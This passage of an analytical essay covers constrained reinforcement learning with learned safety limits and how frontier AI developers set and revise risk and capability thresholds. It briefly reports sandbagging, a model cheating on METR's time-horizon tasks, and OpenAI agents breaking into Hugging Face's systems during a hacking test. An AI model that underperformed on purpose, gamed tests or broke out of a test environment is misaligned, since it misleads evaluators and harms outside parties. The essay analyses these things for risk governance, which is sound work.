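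The full bounds are far weaker than this example suggests. For the delivery robot, if every situation can lead to any other, the two terms of the pessimistic shortfall bound that grow with $T$ total about 170,000 points after 10,000 trips, even with every hidden constant set to 1. A robot that earned no safety points, against a limit of 10 per trip, would fall short by only 100,000. The bound stays above the worst possible shortfall until at least about 40,000 trips. The theorems therefore show how the totals grow in the long run but give no useful guarantee for the first 10,000 trips.

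Zuo and He conclude that pessimistic limits reduce both violations and reward, and that optimistic limits increase both. But for a single limit, the upper bounds on shortfall for the two methods differ only in a smaller extra term and in a constant that depends on how much room the limit leaves, so they can't show which method violates the limit less. The conclusion is plausible, since a stricter limit should make the robot more careful. An experiment could test it, but the paper doesn't report one.

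### A limit that moves

Zuo and He say that the limit may change over time, and they designed the growing window for this case. However, their proof of the confidence radius assumes a single fixed mean. If the mean changes, the average approximates the past limits in the window, which may differ from the current limit by more than the radius.

Suppose the limit is 5 for the first 5,000 trips and then jumps to 8, perhaps because a school has opened on the route. The robot reads the limit once per trip and averages the readings in a window covering the most recent half of its history. At trip 5,100, only 100 of the 2,550 readings in the window are new, so the estimate is 5.1. Adding the radius of 1.7 gives a pessimistic limit of 6.8, still well below 8. The last of the old readings leaves the window at trip 10,000. If the jump had come at trip 50,000, this would have taken until trip 100,000,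 so the longer the robot has been running, the more slowly it adapts.

The window beats an average of the whole history, which would still be 6.5 at trip 10,000. But if the limit never moves, the window only throws away good data, and the bounds get worse as $\gamma$ gets smaller. The theorems cover this case, in which the robot would do better without a window.

### When a safe trip cancels an unsafe one

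In both of SPOT's totals, a good trip can make up for a bad one. If the robot's policies alternate between expected safety scores of 4 and 8, with a limit of 6, the shortfalls are +2 and −2, and their sum never rises above 2. Yet every second policy breaches the limit. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, count only the breaches:

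$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\alpha - V_g^{\pi_t}\big]_+, \qquad [x]_+ = \max(0,x).$$

By this measure, the alternating robot has a total violation of 10,000 points after 10,000 trips. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) instead put the plus sign outside the sum, so safe episodes can still cancel unsafe ones.

A signed total is reasonable for something like a fuel budget, where using less at one time makes up for using more at another, but it is unsuitable for injuries. Zuo and colleagues give two more examples where it is unsuitable: a power grid, where each violation adds mechanical or thermal stress, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may cause irreversible harm. Even the one-sided total uses the *expected* score of each policy, so it doesn't count a bad trip made under a policy that is safe on average.

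This kind of alternation can easily happen in practice. While the robot is unsafe, the multiplier rises, often further than necessary. The robot then becomes overcautious, the multiplier falls too far, and the robot becomes unsafe again. Zuo and colleagues' algorithm, FlexDOME, damps these swings by giving the policy a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, which prevents abrupt changes, and by pulling the multiplier slightly towards zero at every update.

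### A margin that shrinks

FlexDOME also adds a safety margin $m_t$. On trip $t$ the robot aims for a score of at least $\hat\alpha_t + m_t$, where $\hat\alpha_t$ is the average of all readings so far. FlexDOME assumes one fixed mean limit for all situations and actions, so it can pool every reading. For the delivery robot, pooling gives a confidence radius of 0.80 after 100 trips and 0.08 after 10,000. This is about a tenth of SPOT's radius, even for a combination that SPOT visits on every trip.

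The margin shrinks roughly as $t^{-1/6}$, and Zuo and colleagues derive this rate from a pair of inequalities. Let $E_t$ measure how far the current policy still is from its target, and let $\tau_t$ be the strength of the damping (unrelated to the blending weight in SPOT). Let $\Xi$ be the *slack*, the amount by which some policy can exceed the limit. Once the margin is at most half the slack,

$$\text{breach} \le \Big[E_t + \tfrac{4H}{\Xi}\tau_t - m_t\Big]_+, \qquad \text{reward loss} \le E_t + H\ln(A)\,\tau_t + \tfrac{H}{\Xi}m_t.$$

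The margin reduces the breach but increases the loss of reward. The learning error and the damping shrink at least as fast as about $t^{-1/6}$. If the margin starts large enough and shrinks at that rate, it eventually exceeds both, and the breaches stop. Shrinking it faster would eventually leave the errors uncovered, and shrinking it more slowly would waste reward.

The resulting bounds are $\tilde O(1)$ for the one-sided violation and $\tilde O(T^{5/6})$ for the one-sided loss of reward, so the total violation stays nearly constant however long the system runs. In earlier algorithms with one-sided guarantees for the latest policy, the violation bounds grew as $T^{6/7}$ or faster. Other earlier algorithms had bounds of $\sqrt T$ for both totals, but their convergence guarantees applied to an average of past policies, which can look safe even if the latest policy isn't.

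The robot gives up a lot of reward. Over a million trips, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000, while $T^{5/6}$ is 100,000. To halve the average loss per trip, the robot needs 64 times as many trips, compared with four times at the square-root rate.

Zuo and colleagues also prove that the latest policy eventually has no violation. The proof assumes the system already knows its environment, so it doesn't account for the estimation errors a system would make while learning its limit.

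These bounds assume the readings are unbiased. If the readings are too lenient on average, the robot's violation of the estimated limit would stay nearly constant, but its violation of the true requirement could keep growing once the margin fell below the bias.

### How large the constant is

Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on randomly generated environments with 20 states, five actions, five steps and one limit. They chose environments in which reward and safety conflicted, and averaged the results over five runs. The limit was fixed and known in one set of experiments, while in the other the system had to estimate it from noisy readings.

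With noisy readings, FlexDOME kept violations near zero in each episode. The two algorithms it was compared with, a basic multiplier method and UOpt-RPGPD by Kitamura and colleagues (2024), swung back and forth and accumulated violations. With a fixed limit, FlexDOME was again safer but earned slightly less reward than UOpt-RPGPD. When the researchers removed the damping, the swings returned. A version given the true limit did hardly better than the one that estimated it, which is unsurprising because 1,000 episodes provide 5,000 readings of the same number.

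In the experiments, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theorem's margin by $10^{-5}$ because it was overly conservative. Under their formula, with a 5% chance of error and the most favourable slack possible, the margin for these environments would start at about 19,500 points, although an episode can earn at most 5. The margin would take more than $10^{24}$ episodes to fall to half the slack, which is where the proof's main argument begins. For all earlier episodes, the proof allows the largest possible breach. The total breach allowed is constant in the sense that it doesn't depend on $T$, but no real system would run long enough to benefit from the guarantee.

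Multiplying the margin by $10^{-5}$ makes it start at around 0.2 points, a sensible size on a scale of 5. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that a small, shrinking margin combined with damping works well in small artificial environments, but they provide little support for the guarantee, which applies to a margin 100,000 times larger.

Avoiding breaches takes more data even when the limit is known. Liu and colleagues calculate how many episodes an algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy under a given limit on cost. If the policy must not exceed the limit at all, their bound rises by a factor of $H^2/\zeta^2$, where $\zeta$ now stands for the slack. For a ten-step task ($H = 10$) with a slack of 2, the bound is 25 times as high as when small breaches are acceptable. The algorithm also has to aim for a stricter limit than the real one to make up for its optimistic estimates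 of cost.

A system can avoid breaches from the first episode if it starts from behaviour that is already safe. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its method runs stays within the limits. The method overestimates costs, unlike SPOT, which overestimates safety. But the developer must know the limits, a policy that is strictly within them, and that policy's cost. The paper's example of such a policy is a cautious rule-based controller for a self-driving car. Without one, the method can only keep the total violation below a constant. A developer who doesn't know the limit will also find it hard to be sure that a starting policy is within it, unless the policy is cautious enough to meet any plausible limit.

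### Meeting the average and failing the readings

SPOT and FlexDOME both estimate the mean of the readings. If the requirement itself varies, a limit set at the mean is too lenient for many people, as in the chat company's survey of settings.

Suppose the delivery robot's readings follow a bell curve with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and each reading is one customer's true requirement. A robot that scores 6 would fail half of the customers. To satisfy 95% of them, a robot would need to score about 8.5.

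A pessimistic limit satisfies more customers, but only while data are scarce. If the robot just meets SPOT's pessimistic limit and the estimate is right on average, it satisfies 95% of customers after about 1,200 visits. After 10,000 visits the limit has fallen to 6.9, and the robot satisfies only 72%. With unlimited data the share drops to half. The algorithm would still be working as designed, because the radius measures uncertainty about the mean, which shrinks as data accumulate.

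Zuo and He describe the pessimistic limit as an upper bound on "all possible thresholds". Their theorem shows only that it is probably above the mean.

### Who would supply the readings

Both algorithms assume that a reading of the limit arrives after every action. But ordinary sensors and incident reports measure how much harm the system is causing, not the limit on that harm. If the robot bumps into a pedestrian, the collision adds to its record of harm but doesn't show how many collisions are acceptable.

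The readings would therefore have to come from people or from a physical model. The delivery robot would need 100,000 readings over 10,000 trips. The chat company could ask its users after each conversation what rate of harmful answers they would accept, but few people could answer that well. A label of "safe" or "unsafe", as in the previous section, is much easier to give. If harmful answers also drove away the strictest users, the remaining users would give more lenient readings, so the assistant's harmful behaviour would loosen the company's estimated limit. Neither proof allows for this, because both assume that the source of the readings for a given limit stays the same.

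In FlexDOME's setting, the company could estimate the limit with an ordinary survey before launch instead of collecting readings while the assistant runs. The limit is the same in every situation and doesn't depend on what the system does, so the survey would provide the same information without exposing anyone to harm in the meantime. The system would still have to learn about its environment, but it could start with a good estimate of the limit. Learning the limit during operation makes more sense in SPOT's setting, where the limit depends on the situation and some situations arise only in use.

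Zuo and He use driving and drug dosing as examples. The driving case that fits best is a familiar road in bad weather or poor visibility. A car can measure its tyres' grip with some random error, and more measurements will improve its estimate of a safe following distance. But it must keep separate averages for dry and icy roads. Someone must also decide what chance of a collision is acceptable before the car can convert grip into distance.

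Drug dosing fits less well. If the limit is the highest dose a patient can tolerate, doctors don't get a reading of it from each dose. A patient who does well on 50 milligrams has a limit above 50, and one who falls ill on that dose has a limit below it. Averaging the doses as if they were readings would give a number that depends mostly on which doses the doctors chose. To find a patient's limit more exactly, the doctors would have to keep raising the dose until it caused harm.

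## How thresholds are set for frontier AI models

Developers of *frontier AI models*, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly use thresholds to decide which models need extra safeguards. They have to decide in advance because they can't keep releasing stronger models until one helps somebody build a biological weapon. Doctors have a similar problem on a much smaller scale, since they can find the highest dose a patient tolerates only by risking harm to the patient.

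### Compute, capability and risk

A *compute threshold* is the number of training operations above which a rule applies to a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations counts as posing "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations for its reporting requirement.

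A *capability threshold* describes something a model can do, such as giving working instructions for a biological weapon. A *risk threshold* sets how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. For example, Koessler and colleagues suggest a rule limiting how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

Thresholds that are easier to check are less closely related to harm. A developer can forecast training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, before the model exists, but two models trained with the same compute can differ considerably in capability. Capability tests are more closely related to harm, but they don't measure how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, or how well their targets can defend themselves. Risk estimates include all these factors but are highly unreliable.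 Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and capability as the main trigger for safeguards. They would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds.

### From acceptable risk to a capability limit

To set a capability threshold, the developer or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Next it builds a *risk model*, which traces how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. Finally it sets the threshold at the capability where the estimated risk exceeds the acceptable level. US nuclear regulators similarly use their safety goals to judge which general requirements power plants need.

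The most detailed attempt at the second step concerns hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack. For each, they multiplied four factors to get the expected damage per year:

$$\text{damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}.$$

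Suppose that without AI, 100 attackers each make five attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success per attempt and $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $10 million a year. Now suppose a model that solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks would increase the number of attackers by 20%, the yearly attempts per attacker from five to eight, the chance of success from 2% to 3%, and the damage per success by 20%. No single change is dramatic, but together they raise the expected damage to about $35 million a year.

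If a model that solves 40% of the tasks would lead to $18 million of damage, and the acceptable level is $25 million, the capability threshold is a score of about 48%.

But the four factors are very uncertain. Suppose each has a 95th percentile that is twice its best estimate, a spread ratio of 2. By the square-root rule that toxicologists use for exposure limits, the combined spread ratio is 4. To be 95% confident that damage stays below $25 million, the developer would need a best estimate of $6.25 million or less. That is below the $10 million expected without any AI, so no benchmark score satisfies the condition while the factors remain this uncertain.

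Murray and colleagues had nine cybersecurity experts make such estimates for one of the nine attacks. The experts estimated separately, discussed their disagreements, and then estimated again. Their answers differed much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers, than on probabilities. They also differed more as the tasks a model could solve became harder, which is a problem because capability thresholds are usually set above what current models can do.

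For the other attacks, language models made the estimates instead of experts. When estimating quantities, they often predicted a much smaller effect of AI than the human experts did, and with more certainty. A developer who used them to save time could set a looser limit and too small a margin. Murray and colleagues found that the AI systems then available raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine cases, but advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

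### One link in a risk model

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes building risk models as *Bayesian networks*, which are diagrams in which arrows show how uncertain quantities influence each other. Each quantity has a probability for every combination of its influences. In the paper's example of phishing, or tricking people with fraudulent messages, the chance that an employee opens an email depends on the skill of the AI that wrote it and the quality of the company's email filter.

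One link in this network has published figures. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which 54% of people clicked on a link in AI-made phishing emails, compared with 12% for traditional ones. If a share $a$ of the phishing emails that reach employees comes from AI, the overall click rate is

$$P(\text{click}) = 0.54\,a + 0.12\,(1-a) = 0.12 + 0.42\,a.$$

If AI writes one email in five, the click rate is about 20%. If a company can tolerate a click rate of at most 30%, AI can write no more than 43% of the emails. The network can also be used to calculate the chance that AI wrote an email that an employee clicked. That chance is $0.54 \times 0.2 / 0.204$, or about 53%, although AI wrote only a fifth of the emails. An investigator who counted successful attacks would therefore overestimate how many attackers use AI.

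Defences greatly change the result. In the same experiment, a language model recognised 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. If a filter stopped that share of the AI-made emails, about 1.5% of all those sent would lead to a click, assuming employees were no more likely to fall for the ones that got through. That assumption is optimistic, because an email that gets past the filter may also be unusually good at deceiving people.

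To turn this into a capability threshold, a developer would still need to link a model's test score to the quality of its emails. Jackson and colleagues report that there is no standard method yet for converting test results into such probabilities. Their own network is an illustration, and they did not fit it to data. The 54% also comes from much weaker models than today's.

### Where developers depart from the derivation

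Koessler and colleagues found that developers building risk models mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, without estimating how likely that harm was. Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict if attackers lack access to the model or defenders are prepared, or too loose if a modest capability helps a very large number of attackers.

The developers' thresholds for hacking show how much they leave to judgement. The table summarises some that Jackson and colleagues collected from frameworks published in 2024 and 2025:

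| Developer | Capability that triggers the threshold | What remains to be judged |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | How much help is "sufficient", and what is "severe" |
| Amazon | Help that lets a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them | What help is "material" |
| Microsoft | Help that lets a low- to medium-skilled attacker carry out highly disruptive attacks | What help is "meaningful" |
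| Meta | Automated discovery and use of flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find, at well below black-market prices | How far below |
| Magic | At least a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert attacker to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure | How to measure the cost |

Google DeepMind's definition is close to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, but it contains no figure. Meta starts from outcomes, as recommended in the derivation, and then describes the capabilities that would make them possible. xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which sets the severity part of a risk threshold but not the likelihood.

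Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, also depend on judgement. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. Both statements can be true, but an outsider can't tell how far below the threshold the model was. Anthropic's test for a twofold acceleration of AI progress, which it applied to Claude Opus 5.5, includes a number, but applying it requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

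### How OpenAI moved a model to its highest level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its models' most dangerous capabilities, defines two capability levels. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High model must have adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model must also have them during development.

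In hacking, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests on a model called Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the results as preliminary. Without waiting for final results, the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and monitored the model for risky actions during training and testing.

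The final decision came on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. The company worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it made a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Chrome. Astra did much better on the new test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

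This evidence is impressive, but applying the threshold still required judgment. The first condition refers to "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover a browser, its software and an operating system. A perfect score on a test shows only that the model's ability exceeds what the test can measure. Even if Astra had solved all 20 of the new problems, the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate would be 86%. OpenAI's experts had to judge that the results would carry over to other systems. They could have argued for the lower level, so the decision was reasonably cautious.

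OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days later with extra protections. Once the model had crossed the threshold, the question was whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard with no number attached. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of harmful requests disguised to get past its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make ten such attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would work about 59% of the time. Attempts are not really independent, and the company has other defences, including filters and account monitoring. But the remaining risk depends on how often people try and on what the other layers catch, so a large improvement in one layer is a poor guide to it.

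### When the scoring rule decides

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as failures gives the lowest figure, and counting them as successes gives the highest.

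Suppose a developer had to add safeguards to any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a limit no developer is known to use. GPT-5.6 Sol would be at less than a third of the limit under one scoring rule and nearly seven times the limit under another. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about 24, or 4.6 doublings, which would be a year and a half of progress if time horizons doubled every four months. Under either rule, setting the limit at 35 or 45 hours instead would not change whether this model needed safeguards.

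More test runs wouldn't help, because the three figures measure different things. Cheating is a failure if the limit is meant to show how much honest work a model can do, but it may be the most relevant result if the limit is meant to show how much damage the model could do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a hacking test. Scoring those runs as failures would have lowered the agents' measured capability even though they had just carried out a real attack. The people who set a limit therefore need to write down its scoring rule with it, before anyone tests the model.

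METR doesn't regard its June figures as robust, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A 40-hour limit would therefore be beyond what those tasks can reliably measure, even without the cheating.

### Why tests tend to put models below the threshold

Evaluators have to get a model to show what it can do, which they call *elicitation*. They write instructions, supply tools and allow several attempts. If they do this badly, the model appears weaker than it is. A model can also appear stronger than it is, for example if it saw the answers in training, but Jackson and colleagues point out that capability tests usually establish only a lower bound. Determined attackers may combine a model with other tools and have far more time than the testers. A model could also deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI lists sandbagging among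 the risks it is still developing tests for.

In the breach formula, incomplete elicitation is a bias, $b$, that almost always makes the model look less capable than it is. Suppose the threshold is solving 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Attackers could get the model to solve 60%, but the company's testers only manage 45%. With 100 tasks, the 95% upper bound on the testers' result is 53%, so the company can't conclude that the model is below the threshold. With 400 tasks, the bound falls to 49%, and the company wrongly concludes that the model is below the threshold. More data makes this mistake more likely, as with every unnoticed bias.

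A company could correct for this by setting its alarm lower, for example at 35%. Treating a model as over the threshold when tests can't rule that out, as OpenAI did in August, has a similar effect. Under the earlier rule for minimizing expected loss, if missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as needlessly restricting a harmless one, the company should act once the probability that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 5%. "Cannot rule out" could mean a probability of 1%, 5% or 40%, and OpenAI gave no figure, so the size of this margin is unknown. The margin also disappears if the company concludes from weak tests that it *can* rule the capability out.

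Under this precaution, researchers have to stop work while security improves, and defenders wait longer for a tool that finds flaws in their systems. As models outgrow the available tests, evaluators will be able to rule out fewer dangerous capabilities, so the precaution will apply to more models. Once it applies to every model, it no longer distinguishes between them, and the decision depends almost entirely on the safeguards.

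OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its public release. The company now also prepares *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's standards. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, which helps against weak elicitation because failing to find danger is no longer enough. However, someone must still set the level of risk that counts as acceptable.

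### Measuring risk against a moving baseline

Many developers consider only *marginal risk*, the risk a new model adds to what already exists. One of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a capability is that the risk is "net new". A good argument for this approach is that if an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding a new one would deprive ordinary users of it and hardly hinder an attacker.

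How much risk an AI model appears to add depends on the baseline. In one phishing experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in AI-written emails. That was 42 percentage points more than for traditional phishing emails, but about the same as for emails written by human experts. Even when AI adds almost nothing to a skilled attacker's click rate, it could still make such attacks much cheaper. If the baseline is last year's AI model, a new one might add only a point or two. A developer can therefore describe the same model as a large risk or as none, depending on which baseline it chooses.

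Jackson and colleagues object especially to using earlier AI models as the baseline, because this can gradually normalise an intolerable level of risk. Suppose every developer may release a model that is up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one available. After ten releases that each add the full 10%, the risk is 2.6 times its original level, even though every release complied with the rule. Drug-trial margins allow the same drift when each new drug is compared only with its predecessor. A fixed baseline, such as the risk before a certain date, would prevent this drift. If the risk could rise at most 50% above that baseline, the fifth release would exceed the limit.

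Under a fixed baseline, one careless company can use up the allowance for everyone, and the others would then have to hold back models that add little to the danger. This is a real objection to applying the rule to each company separately, but it is also a reason for a regulator to apply one limit to all of them, since the public bears the total risk.

### How reviewers rate the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining a *risk tolerance*, the maximum risk a company will accept. The thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

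The scores need careful interpretation because most of the reviewers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stricter risk management, and they used a standard that several of them had helped to write. They also scored what companies promise in their documents, and a company may do better or worse than it promises. The finding about risk tolerances is more reliable than the exact percentages, because anyone can check whether a policy contains a figure for acceptable risk.

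It is less clear why the figures are missing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes problems caused by a lack of scientific agreement, by conflict with established risk management, and by failure to do what everyone agrees on. A missing risk tolerance is partly a problem of the third kind, because a company could, without any new research, publish the level of risk it is willing to impose on the public. Showing that a given model stays within that level is the scientific problem. The scores from Stelling and colleagues fit this explanation. A company that matched its best competitor on each criterion would score 75% for governance, where other industries offer ready examples, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk.

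Better methods would not determine how much risk is tolerable. Jackson and colleagues, citing a 2025 University of Oxford survey on thresholds, consider this a question for society rather than statistics.

The law has begun to rely on these documents. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to define risk tiers or other criteria for accepting risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. The fines encourage companies to keep their promises but also to make them vague, because it would be hard to prove in court that a company had broken a promise to add safeguards "as appropriate". The EU code avoids some of this vagueness by requiring tiers or criteria, although each developer still defines its own.

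### Revising a limit as models approach it

A threshold set years in advance will contain mistakes, so a developer needs to be able to change it. But the developer has the strongest incentive to loosen a limit when a valuable model is about to cross it. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. Without a published record of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer changed a threshold to correct a mistake or to avoid the limit. For example, OpenAI suggested in its first framework that a model might count as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out hacking tasks. The company later dropped this figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

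Anthropic made the most disputed revision in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is that a company that stops alone loses influence while its rivals continue, so the public gains little safety. Critics saw the change as the end of an era, and the newsletter Transformer headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

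A pause by one of several equally advanced companies may do little to reduce the total risk. But the new condition makes the limit depend on what competitors do, as marginal risk does. The limit then constrains companies least when the race is closest, which is when they are most tempted to cut corners. If every company adopted the condition and none had a clear lead, none would have to stop, even if all of them considered the risk unacceptable.

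Revision can also make a policy stricter. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company was adding monitoring and introducing safeguards earlier in development. It had learned from the Hugging Face break-in that isolating a model during tests was not enough.

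One simple protection would be to apply a looser rule only to models that have not yet begun testing. The company could then correct its mistakes without loosening the limit for a model it is already testing.

### Whether to put a number on the risk

The case for numerical risk thresholds is that every developer already accepts some risk, and a number makes that risk explicit. Koessler and colleagues add that a common unit, such as expected deaths, would let a company treat the risks from hacking and biological weapons consistently. With separate capability thresholds, it might accept a hundred times more risk in one field than in the other without noticing. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to see its risk estimate first and then decide that it is acceptable. Murray and colleagues argue that specific figures let experts find out exactly where they disagree, whereas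 two people can both call a risk "moderate" and mean quite different things.

The main objection to risk thresholds for frontier AI is that nobody can estimate the risks well. Aviation and nuclear regulators also use very small probabilities, but they have decades of records of part failures. AI developers have few incidents to learn from, their models change every few months, and the most serious harms depend on what hostile people decide to do. A limit on harm also leaves out the benefits of the models' many uses.

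Koessler and colleagues also warn that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to estimate low. Suppose the limit is $25 million of expected damage a year and a company estimates $30 million. If its analysts lower each of the four factors in the risk model by 5%, the estimate falls to $24.4 million and the AI model passes. Experts disagree by much more than 5%, so no reviewer could show that the analysts had done anything wrong. Motivated reasoning can therefore still affect the decision through the estimate, where it is harder to see.

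For these reasons Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. That is sensible given the quality of the estimates, but it leaves companies with the discretion that Stelling and colleagues criticise. The disagreement is mostly about whether to trust the company. People who expect it to use its judgement honestly will see a rigid number as false precision, while those who don't will prefer a crude number that the company can't dispute. Having independent evaluators make the estimates would partly satisfy both groups, because the people choosing the four factors would no longer gain from a low result.

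Rough estimates are more useful for comparing safeguards than for deciding whether a model is safe enough. If analysts overestimate the damage per attack by a factor of two, they overestimate the benefit of every safeguard that prevents attacks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The error matters only when they compare the total expected damage with a limit.
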